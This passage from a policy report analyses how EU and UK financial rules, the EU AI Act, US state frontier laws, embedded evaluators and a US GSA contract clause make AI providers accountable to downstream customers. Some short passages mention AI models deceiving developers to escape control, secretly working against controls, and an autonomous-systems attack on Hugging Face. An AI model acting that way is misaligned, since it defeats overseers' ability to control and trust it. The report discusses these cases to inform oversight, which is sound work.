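The UK has a similar system for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise them jointly. The first four designations, which cover AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle companies, took effect on 13 July 2026.

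On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine firms now designated is an independent model provider. The government expects the total to remain small, and supervision covers only the services that matter to the financial system.

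UK rules require a designated supplier to report serious incidents to regulators and to the financial firms affected. This could warn customers sooner than a chain of contract notices would. The rules wouldn't help the hiring-software firm, which isn't a financial business, and they wouldn't cover every fault in a model's behaviour.

### What the first incident reports show

DORA also gives supervisors data that would normally stay confidential under private contracts. A financial firm must send its regulator a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a second report within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the second.

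Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). About 29%, or roughly 980, began with a failure at a third party. The authorities count other financial firms and infrastructure providers as third parties, so the figure isn't the share caused by cloud or AI companies. Cybersecurity incidents made up 10% of the total.

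These figures support DORA's focus on suppliers but overstate the number of separate failures, because every bank affected by a supplier's failure has to file its own report. A single fault can therefore add dozens of incidents to the count. The count also leaves out the roughly 15% of reported incidents for which firms hadn't filed a final report by 5 February 2026. The authorities warn that reporting practices still vary between countries and sectors.

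Only about 3% of incidents led to a reported financial recovery. About half of the incidents caused either no reported costs or costs below €1,000, and around a third of the entries on recoveries were unusable. These data therefore can't be used to estimate how often a liability cap stopped a bank from recovering a large loss.

They also can't show how often AI models go wrong. The report doesn't count AI incidents separately, and DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems. An outage at a model provider could qualify if it harmed a bank's services, but an update that made the model unfair to women might not, even if it affected thousands of people.

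### The July 2026 statement on frontier AI

The European Supervisory Authorities discussed the most advanced AI models in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*, published on 31 July 2026. They were mainly worried that attackers could use these models to find and exploit software weaknesses faster than banks could repair them. They encouraged financial firms to scan their systems continuously, install security fixes faster and enforce security standards throughout their supply chains.

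The statement also asks firms to consider risks from their own use of frontier models, but its practical examples concern cyberattacks. None describes a bank checking whether an update has made a model less accurate or more biased. The focus on cyberattacks is understandable, because an attack on a shared supplier could stop payments at many banks at once, but it leaves banks to manage model behaviour largely through their other controls.

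Goodwin notes that the statement creates no new legal duties for suppliers. Goodwin still expects financial firms to ask AI suppliers more detailed questions, including how they govern model development and what they know about a model's limits and likely failures. A bank could make satisfactory answers a condition of buying and write them into the contract. DORA would support the bank's questions about resilience, but the bank would have to negotiate any promise about fairness or accuracy on its own.

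The supervisors have also begun adding AI-related risks to their method for examining critical suppliers, and will continue this work in 2027. They have asked some of those suppliers how they manage the new cyber risks. If the supervisors also asked about changes in model behaviour, Google, Microsoft and AWS would have to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't have the same duty unless the authorities designated them as critical suppliers too.

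## Duties that law places directly on model providers

DORA forbids a bank to sign a contract without an audit clause, so the bank still has to find a supplier that will agree to one. Legislators can remove the need for agreement by placing the duty on the model provider. The provider then has to test its model or report a failure even if no customer has asked, and the hiring-software firm benefits as much as a bank does.

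But the provider usually owes such a duty to a regulator. If it reports a fault to a government office that keeps the report confidential, the software firm will keep using the faulty model to rank applicants. The value of each duty to a downstream firm depends on whether the firm can see or use the result.

### Documentation under Article 53 of the EU AI Act

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models whatever the customer does with them. Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025 for new models and have until 2 August 2027 for older ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

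A provider must prepare one set of documents for the AI Office and another for "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on its model. The hiring-software firm is a downstream provider, but an employer that only subscribes to the software is not, so the employer has to get its information from the firm. Heaton (2026), in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, tells small British companies that the Act places almost no direct duties on them but gives them something to ask their suppliers for.

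The Act's annexes list the minimum contents of each set.

| Information | For the AI Office, on request | For downstream firms |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, input formats | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Methods for detecting bias in the data | Yes | Not required |
| Results of the provider's own evaluations | Yes | Not required |
| Computing power used in training | Yes | Not required |

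The minimum list does not include the bias methods or the evaluation results, which the software firm would most like to see. The firm can argue for more because Article 53 also requires the provider to keep the documents up to date and to give downstream firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations through them. If the provider discovers that its model marks down applicants with career gaps, documents that omit this hardly give a good understanding of its limitations.

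On this reading, Article 53 comes closer to an incident notice about model behaviour than anything in the suppliers' standard contracts, but it is still a weak substitute. The Act sets no deadline for the update and doesn't require the provider to alert anyone, so the firm would have to keep checking the documents. The provider can also withhold trade secrets.

Under a voluntary Code of Practice, signatories including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise to answer a downstream firm's request for further necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The software firm could ask whether the provider has compared the model's scores for men and women, and what it found. If the firm gets no proper answer, the Act lets it complain to the AI Office. The Commission can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

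A complaint to the AI Office is much cheaper than a lawsuit, and no liability cap limits the fine. Anthropic's contract also requires each party to obey the laws that apply to its role, so a breach of Article 53 might be a breach of contract too. But the complaining firm would receive none of the fine, and its contract claim would still fall under the cap. The AI Office can also choose which complaints to pursue.

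Enforcement has only just begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Heaton, the questions concerned security, independent external evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. In November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Such questions may make providers more careful, but providers give their answers to officials, not to customers.

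#### Open models and modified models

Article 53 exempts providers from its documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, unless the model poses a systemic risk. If the software firm downloaded a small open model, it could therefore have no right to documentation from the developer. It could use the weights to run its own tests, though, and these may well be more useful than the documentation.

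The firm is also unlikely to become a model provider by adapting a model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, a company that modifies a model counts as its provider only in limited cases. The rough threshold is a modification that uses one third of the computing power that went into the original model. Training a large model further on a few thousand job applications would use far less.

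### Serious incidents under Article 55

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests. It must also reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

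The Act's definition of a serious incident is broader than the contracts' definitions, which cover only attacks and leaks. It includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. EU law forbids sex discrimination in hiring, so a model that led employers to reject women could cause a reportable incident.

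Under the Code of Practice, the provider has 15 days to report a breach of fundamental rights after it learns that its model was involved. It has 10 days to report a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider will often learn of an incident from its customers, and under the Code it should make reporting easy for them. But Article 55 does not require the provider to tell its customers about incidents. Suppose three software firms tell the provider that its model ranks women too low. The provider informs the AI Office within 15 days and corrects the model. The correction helps a fourth firm's future applicants, but nobody has to tell that firm about the fault, so it has no reason to recheck the applicants it has already rejected.

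### Written agreements under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) applies when a company builds a high-risk AI system, such as recruitment software, from parts that others supply. The company and its supplier must specify in a written agreement the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the company needs to comply with the Act. This duty binds both sides, whereas DORA puts the duty to obtain its clauses mainly on the bank.

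The EU has recently made it clearer that AI models count as components. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by a Brussels think tank, read the old wording on "components" as including models. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, names AI models. The Act as adopted in 2024 didn't list breaches of Article 25(4) among those that lead to fines. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported in April that parliamentary officials also wanted to make these breaches punishable.

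The software firm needs this agreement because it carries the final responsibility. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a paper by university researchers and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turns the Act's requirements into questions for a firm in this position about risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The firm can keep records and arrange human oversight by itself, but it can't describe how the provider selected the training data, and it can test the model's accuracy only from outside.

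The parties can still disagree about what is "necessary". The firm might ask for the provider's bias tests, advance notice of updates and access for an auditor. The provider might offer its standard documentation and an API key, and argue that the firm can do the rest. A provider that dislikes the duty could also forbid recruitment uses in its terms, and the firm would again have to look for a supplier willing to sell to it.

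Voluntary template terms from the AI Office would shorten these disputes. The office hadn't published any by November 2026, although public buyers already had EU model clauses.

The open-source exception is narrower here than in Article 53. Developers who publish tools or components under an open licence are exempt, but those who publish general-purpose models aren't. It is hard to see how the duty will work when a firm downloads a model from a developer that doesn't know the firm exists. One of them would have to propose an agreement, and the developer earns nothing from signing one.

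None of this applies to the hiring software yet. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A firm that signs a two-year contract early in 2027 will still be bound by it when the recruitment duties begin. It should ask now for a clause that lets it reopen the contract then.

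### Incident reports and audits in three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. Their main duties fall on large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

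| Law | What the provider reports | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
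| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | New York State |

Neither American law requires the provider to tell its customers. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services is to publish a yearly summary, but without identifying the companies, so a customer couldn't tell whether its own supplier had reported anything.

The laws also concern much larger harms than a biased ranking. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Critical safety incidents include harm from such a risk, as well as cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control, if this materially increases the danger of a catastrophe. If a model unfairly rejected 100,000 women, that would probably not meet either definition.

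#### Published safety policies

The safety frameworks that large developers must publish are more useful to customers. SB 53 requires these developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about whether they do. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part.

California's SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, which partly makes up for the absence of Anthropic's safety policies from its contract with customers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Customers can't sue under the Act, but they can read the framework, compare it with a rival's and report a suspected breach. New York's law also requires published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE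 Act* (2026).

#### The Illinois audits

The Illinois law goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The published terms of Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer customers a comparable audit.

However, a customer can't choose what the auditor examines, and frontier laws focus on catastrophic risks. The hiring-software firm might learn from an audit that its supplier follows its own policy on biological weapons, but learn nothing about how the model treats women. The audit is still useful, because a provider that ignores one safety policy may well ignore others.

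### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two model providers have given outsiders access without waiting for a law to require it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

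OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares three of the arrangements. Its information on OpenAI comes from the evaluators' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

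| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risk assessments | Whether models secretly work against their developer's controls | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in agreed categories and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request them for confidential information | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |

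METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

#### What the evaluators can publish

The evaluators publish their conclusions, so any customer can read and share them. The software firm could show an employer METR's report, but not OpenAI's security report, which is confidential.

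METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

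OpenAI's restrictions are different. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

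In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

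#### How independent are they?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted.

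METR has at least shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report, and outsiders without that access could not have checked the company's reasoning as thoroughly.

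The point about revocable authority is harder to answer, because a company could end the arrangement after a critical report or narrow the evaluators' access the next time. Legislation can remove that option, as Illinois has done for audits in general. Financial supervisors can already inspect critical suppliers under DORA without the suppliers' consent.

### One central audit or many customer audits

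A central audit saves a lot of work. If a model provider had 10,000 business customers and 1% of them used an annual audit right, it would host 100 inspections a year, about two a week. Most inspectors would ask the same questions. Each inspection would also bring in people who might leak training methods or model weights, so a provider has good reason to prefer one trusted team.

That team can also see things that a customer's auditor probably can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise earlier, while the developer is training the model or using it internally. Apollo cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers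 every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. A firm that tests the model through an API can't observe any of this.

But a central auditor can easily miss a fault that matters to one product. Suppose the auditor tests a model on ten tasks, and the model scores women 2 points lower than men when it ranks job applications but treats them equally in the other nine. The average gap is 0.2 points, which may look harmless in a general report, although the hiring-software firm's customers get the full 2-point gap.

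The firm's own software can also change the result. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said of AI agents that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. The firm's instructions might create a bias that the model doesn't show elsewhere, or correct one that it does. Even a central audit of job rankings would test the model with someone else's instructions rather than the firm's.

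Relying on a few auditors also means that one auditor's mistake may mislead every customer instead of just one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so outsiders need to see the evidence as well as the evaluator's judgment. Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from seeing the evidence behind much of METR's assessment. Some secrecy is justified because the details could help criminals or competitors, but customers then have to take the conclusion on trust.

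It would be better to divide the work between a central auditor and the software firm. The auditor could check whether the provider compares men's and women's scores before each update, investigates complaints and corrects the faults it finds. The software firm, which knows its product best, could run its paired job applications on the finished version.

This would still leave the firm waiting for news of faults that its tests don't cover. An auditor who visits once a year can't provide that news, and the American reports go to state officials. Legislators could require providers to send affected customers a short version of each report, without the details an attacker could use. The requirement would also have to cover faults like the career-gap one, which nobody currently has to report in California or New York.

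## The US government's proposed contract clause for language models

Governments can also set conditions for AI when they buy it. US federal agencies often order from contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) already set up, so a clause that GSA adds to those contracts can apply to a large part of the government's purchases. On 6 March 2026, GSA proposed a clause for AI suppliers, numbered 552.239-7001. It published a heavily revised draft in June and the final wording at the end of September. The clause took effect on 19 October.

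Suppose a federal agency subscribes to the hiring software through a GSA contract. The software firm is then the prime contractor, meaning the company that deals directly with the government. The firm rents Claude through AWS. Neither AWS nor Anthropic is a party to the GSA contract, so under the rule of privity neither owes the agency anything under it. The proposed clause is meant to bind them through the firm. If the US government can't bind a model provider this way, a private employer is unlikely to be able to.

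### Striking out a term and adding one

The government could already ignore some of the terms its officials click to accept. Clause 52.232-39 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, introduced in 2013, applies to licences and terms of service that require the government to indemnify a supplier. An open-ended promise to pay could commit money that Congress hasn't approved, which the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids. The clause makes such a term unenforceable against the government and treats it as deleted, even if someone clicked "I agree". GSA's own version, adopted in 2018, covers more terms. Under it, for example, a supplier can't materially change its terms without the government's signed agreement.

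These rules work without the supplier's cooperation because the government is only refusing to be bound. They protect only the government, so an agency that bought directly from OpenAI could disregard an unlawful indemnity, but the hiring-software firm would still owe OpenAI the indemnity in its own contract. A flow-down duty is harder to enforce because someone must first agree to take it on.

Flow-down clauses are routine in federal contracts. A builder that hires an electrician for a government office can make the government's terms a condition of the job. The electrician has a good reason to accept, since the job exists only because of that contract. A software company, by contrast, usually signs up with a model provider once and uses the model for all its customers, so the provider loses very little revenue if the company loses one government order.

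### What the March draft asked for

The March 2026 draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* covered every contract for AI capabilities. It took precedence over the commercial terms of the contractor and of any "Service Provider", a company that provides, operates or licenses the AI but is not a party to the contract.

Precedence settles a conflict between the agency and the software firm, but it doesn't change the firm's contract with Anthropic. If the two contracts conflict, the agency and Anthropic can each hold the firm to their own contract with it. The draft put this risk on the firm by making it, as the contractor, responsible for the service provider's compliance with the clause.

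#### Incidents and changes in behaviour

The draft clause required the contractor or service provider to report a confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until it was resolved, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. The draft took its definition of an incident from a federal cybersecurity law, so an update that made the model give women lower scores would not normally count as an incident.

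A separate paragraph of the proposed clause required the contractor to warn the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially increased biased outputs, weakened safety guardrails, or made the model's answers less truthful. Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS do not promise this kind of notice in their main contracts.

The duty had some gaps. The seven days began only when the contractor identified the change, even if the model provider had known about it for weeks. The paragraph also covered only changes, so it wouldn't apply if somebody discovered that the model had penalised career gaps since its release. And the parties to an individual order could agree to rewrite this paragraph, but not the one on incident reports.

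The draft also required the contractor to make reasonable efforts to offer agencies access to a successor model before it replaced the old one, for 30 days if it was a major version or 15 days if it was a minor version. An agency could use that time to test the successor, for example by repeating a bias audit.

#### Government testing

The government could run automated tests of the AI for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time, using its own benchmarks, and the contractor had to supply the tools. For example, an agency could test the hiring software on a thousand pairs of applications without asking Anthropic for an audit, and suspend the software if it failed.

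Under the draft, the government didn't have to reveal its benchmarks. Secrecy makes it harder for a supplier to tune a model to the test, but a supplier that fails may not know what to fix. The draft allowed the government to share results to help with repairs but didn't require it to.

Outside testing couldn't show how Anthropic had trained the model. For that, the clause required the contractor to provide existing documentation on request, including known biases and testing methods. Article 53 of the EU AI Act doesn't expressly entitle downstream firms to that much information. But the contractor could hand over only what Anthropic had given it, and the clause didn't require Anthropic to run new tests.

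#### Any lawful government purpose

The draft clause gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI for any lawful purpose during the contract. It also barred the AI from refusing requests because of the contractor's or provider's "discretionary policies", though it didn't require the provider to retrain the AI. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the proposal came soon after a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense over similar wording.

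This part of the draft could have made AI less safe. Many harmful uses are legal, and a supplier's usage policy is one of the few safety obligations in these contracts. The government can reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful work an agency may do, but the draft would have overridden every such policy, including those on dangers legislators haven't yet considered.

### Four roles in the June draft

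GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) opened the revised draft to public comment on 17 June. The clause now covered only large language models that processed government data. It exempted models in common commercial products, such as word processors, and uses incidental to what the agency was buying.

GSA also split the vague term "Service Provider" into four roles, each with its own flow-down clause. The table applies the definitions in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) to the hiring software.

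| Role | What the company does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs, trains or makes available the underlying model | Anthropic |
| System operator | Hosts and runs the model | AWS |
| System integrator | Chooses and configures the model for a particular use | The software firm |
| Service provider | Delivers the finished product to the government | The software firm |

Each flow-down clause passed on specific paragraphs of the main clause. The software firm would have needed Anthropic to accept the clause for developers and AWS to accept the one for operators. Dividing the duties makes sense, because AWS can control where it stores job applications but can't explain why a new version of Claude ranks them differently.

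The draft eased the firm's own responsibility too. The firm had to exercise "due diligence" in choosing and overseeing its suppliers, and report within 72 hours any known failure to follow the clause. It could show this diligence through the flow-down clauses or an attestation, a statement from someone with authority at the supplier that the supplier had met the requirements. An attestation saves the firm from renegotiating its contract, but *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that it relies heavily on the supplier's statement being accurate and complete.

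GSA narrowed the licence to the work described in the contract. It added protection for source code, model weights and trade secrets, and replaced a ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize" the use of American-controlled models. According to Letson and colleagues, the ban on discretionary refusals remained.

The notice duties became stricter, keeping the seven-day warning and also requiring the contractor to give 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model. The software firm could pass on Anthropic's 60-day retirement notices in time, but Google promises no such notice for Gemini.

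### Can a small contractor make a model provider sign?

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, told GSA that the major model providers use "standardized, non-negotiable terms of service" and don't write individual attestations for customers (*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026). If so, contractors could use neither option in the June draft.

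The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, made much the same argument. It said contractors would in practice have to make duties "flow up" to companies they had no leverage over, and asked GSA to limit the clause to model developers. PSC (2026), in comments submitted in August, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A contractor can download such a model without dealing with the company that made it.

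These associations represent companies that would be liable under the clause, so they have an interest in stressing its difficulties. The two longer submissions give no example of a contractor that asked for these terms and was turned down. But the associations' account is consistent with the model providers' published terms.

On 11 June three Republican senators, Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd, raised similar concerns in a letter to GSA. They wrote that the clause made contractors liable for AI suppliers that had no direct contract with the government. They cited a recent defence law that limits the clauses the Pentagon can require in subcontracts for commercial products. The Business Software Alliance acknowledges that the law doesn't bind GSA and won't take effect until the Pentagon publishes a list of permitted clauses.

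#### What a safe harbour would do

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked for a safe harbour, which would excuse a contractor if the model provider refused to change its terms, disclose information or otherwise cooperate. A safe harbour is fair to a small contractor that has done all it can. But it would let the provider refuse without losing business, because the contractor could keep selling the same model to the government.

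Under a strict rule, a provider that refuses the clause risks losing more revenue. Suppose 500 government contractors each spend $40,000 a year on one provider's models. No single contract justifies much of a lawyer's time, but if none of the 500 can sell to the government without the clause, $20 million a year depends on it. The provider could write one addendum for all of them, as some suppliers did for financial firms under DORA. Or it could sell to agencies only directly, in which case the small contractors would lose their government business.

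The contractors' case for leniency is also stronger for some duties than for others. They objected that they would often not know when someone else's model changed. That is a serious objection to the 30 days' advance notice, which the software firm can't give unless its provider announces the change first. The objection is weaker against the seven-day warning, because that period starts only when the contractor identifies the change, and the firm could identify many changes itself by running paired applications every day.

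#### Negotiating with the provider directly

The coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the leading model providers itself and publish a list of those it had accepted. Contractors could then choose a model from the list. The one buyer large enough to make providers listen would do the bargaining, and hundreds of small firms would not have to repeat it.

GSA already has agreements with the two largest independent providers. *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (Jamison, 2026) reports a 27-month agreement for discounted access to OpenAI's models, and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports a 40% discount on Claude with no minimum purchase. If GSA put its clause in a direct agreement with a provider, it could enforce the clause without any flow-down. But this would help an agency that uses the hiring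 software only if the agreement also covered models that the government uses through other companies' products.

### The final clause follows the data

GSA dropped the four roles after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that under the final clause, a contractor has to pass terms only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, had asked for this approach, arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

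*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the term "subcontractor" includes any supplier that provides goods or services in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. If the software firm sent an agency's job applications directly to Anthropic, Anthropic would be a subcontractor, even if it didn't know about the agency.

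This is a sensible way to protect the applications, but it works less well for model safety. If the firm runs its own copy of an open-weight model, the terms don't cover the developer, because the developer never receives the applications. The same might happen if the firm uses Claude on Bedrock, where AWS runs the model. AWS would have to accept the terms, but Anthropic, which trains Claude and knows most about its faults, might not handle any of the data. The June draft would have required terms for Anthropic as the developer, whether or not it handled the data.

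The prime contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause. It must make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and show its compliance through flow-downs, attestations and records of its checks. It now has to report violations within 72 hours only if they are material. These changes make it easier for a small firm to explain what it tried, but the clause doesn't give it a new way to make a provider agree.

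GSA also limited what a contractor can owe for removing an AI system after the government ends the contract for cause. The March version had no limit, the June version left the percentage blank, and the final clause caps these costs at 25% of the affected order's value. If an agency paid the software firm $60,000 for a year's subscription, the firm would owe at most $15,000 for removal, which it could probably afford.

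#### Not yet a permanent rule

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets it change its contracting practice without waiting for a formal rule. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in the November update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that many agencies order from. A formal rulemaking is to follow, with another round of public comment.

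By early December the clause had been in force for less than seven weeks, which is too short to tell whether model providers will sign the terms, send contractors a standard attestation, or leave contractors to rely on records of their own efforts.

### Safety and the clause's other aims

The clause is mainly meant to protect government data. It also covers where models come from and whether their answers are politically neutral. Much of it has little to do with how safely a model behaves. The table tracks one or two duties for each aim across the three versions.

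| Aim | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: warning of worse behaviour | Within 7 days | Within 7 days | Within 7 days |
| Safety: government tests | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Data control: AI outputs the government claims | All, with few exceptions | Also those based on the contractor's own data | Excludes the contractor's underlying data |
| Sourcing: foreign AI | Banned | American-controlled models preferred | Foreign-control terms need not flow down to fully open models |
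| Neutrality | No "ideological dogmas", with diversity policies as an example | No "ideological dogmas" | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |

The two safety duties changed least, although contractors had asked GSA to soften the warnings. The government gained more power to act on test results. Earlier drafts let it suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with the performance problems, whereas it may now suspend a model at any time.

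#### Political neutrality

The neutrality rules came from a July 2025 executive order that requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia were among the companies with concerns about the June draft, and the principles were a major complaint. Four civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, also criticised the principles in a joint letter.

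GSA removed most of this language. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the remaining words could still help an administration put political pressure on vendors, but much less than before.

The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause lists in the same sentence as bias and safety. Corynne McSherry of the EFF supported testing for bias but didn't know what ideological content meant. An agency testing the hiring software, for example, could discover that the model marks women down. If the firm then corrected the scores, another official could call the correction ideological and suspend the software.

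#### Data control

Strict data rules can hinder safety monitoring. The June draft required controls that kept providers' staff from viewing government data during normal operations. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA whether people could still review the data for safety or abuse. Anthropic reserves the right to conduct such reviews for some models. Without them, it might not notice that a criminal was using an official's stolen account to plan a cyberattack. But the reviews would also let a private company's staff read job applications and confidential government documents.

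The coalition also warned that a contractor that found a defect during government work couldn't use what it had learned to repair the product for everyone. This seems overstated, because the wording the coalition quotes forbids this only when the feedback contains government data or confidential information. If the hiring software mishandled an agency's applications, the firm could reproduce the fault with invented applications and send those to the model provider.

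The clause requires the contractor to notify only the government, so other customers would get the repair but not necessarily a warning. The same is true under Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

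## Negotiations between governments and technology suppliers

Contractors who objected to GSA's clause suggested that the agency negotiate directly with the leading model providers. The Dutch government began similar negotiations with Microsoft in 2018 and won better terms on personal data for its own staff. Microsoft then offered similar terms to businesses that had not asked for them.

A government can also use its bargaining power against a safety obligation. In 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic remove two limits on the use of Claude.

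### How the Dutch government bargained with Microsoft

SLM Rijk, an office in the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, negotiates with Microsoft for about 300,000 government workstations. The ministry hired the consultancy Privacy Company to carry out a data protection impact assessment of Microsoft Office. The company published the findings in November 2018 in *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise*.

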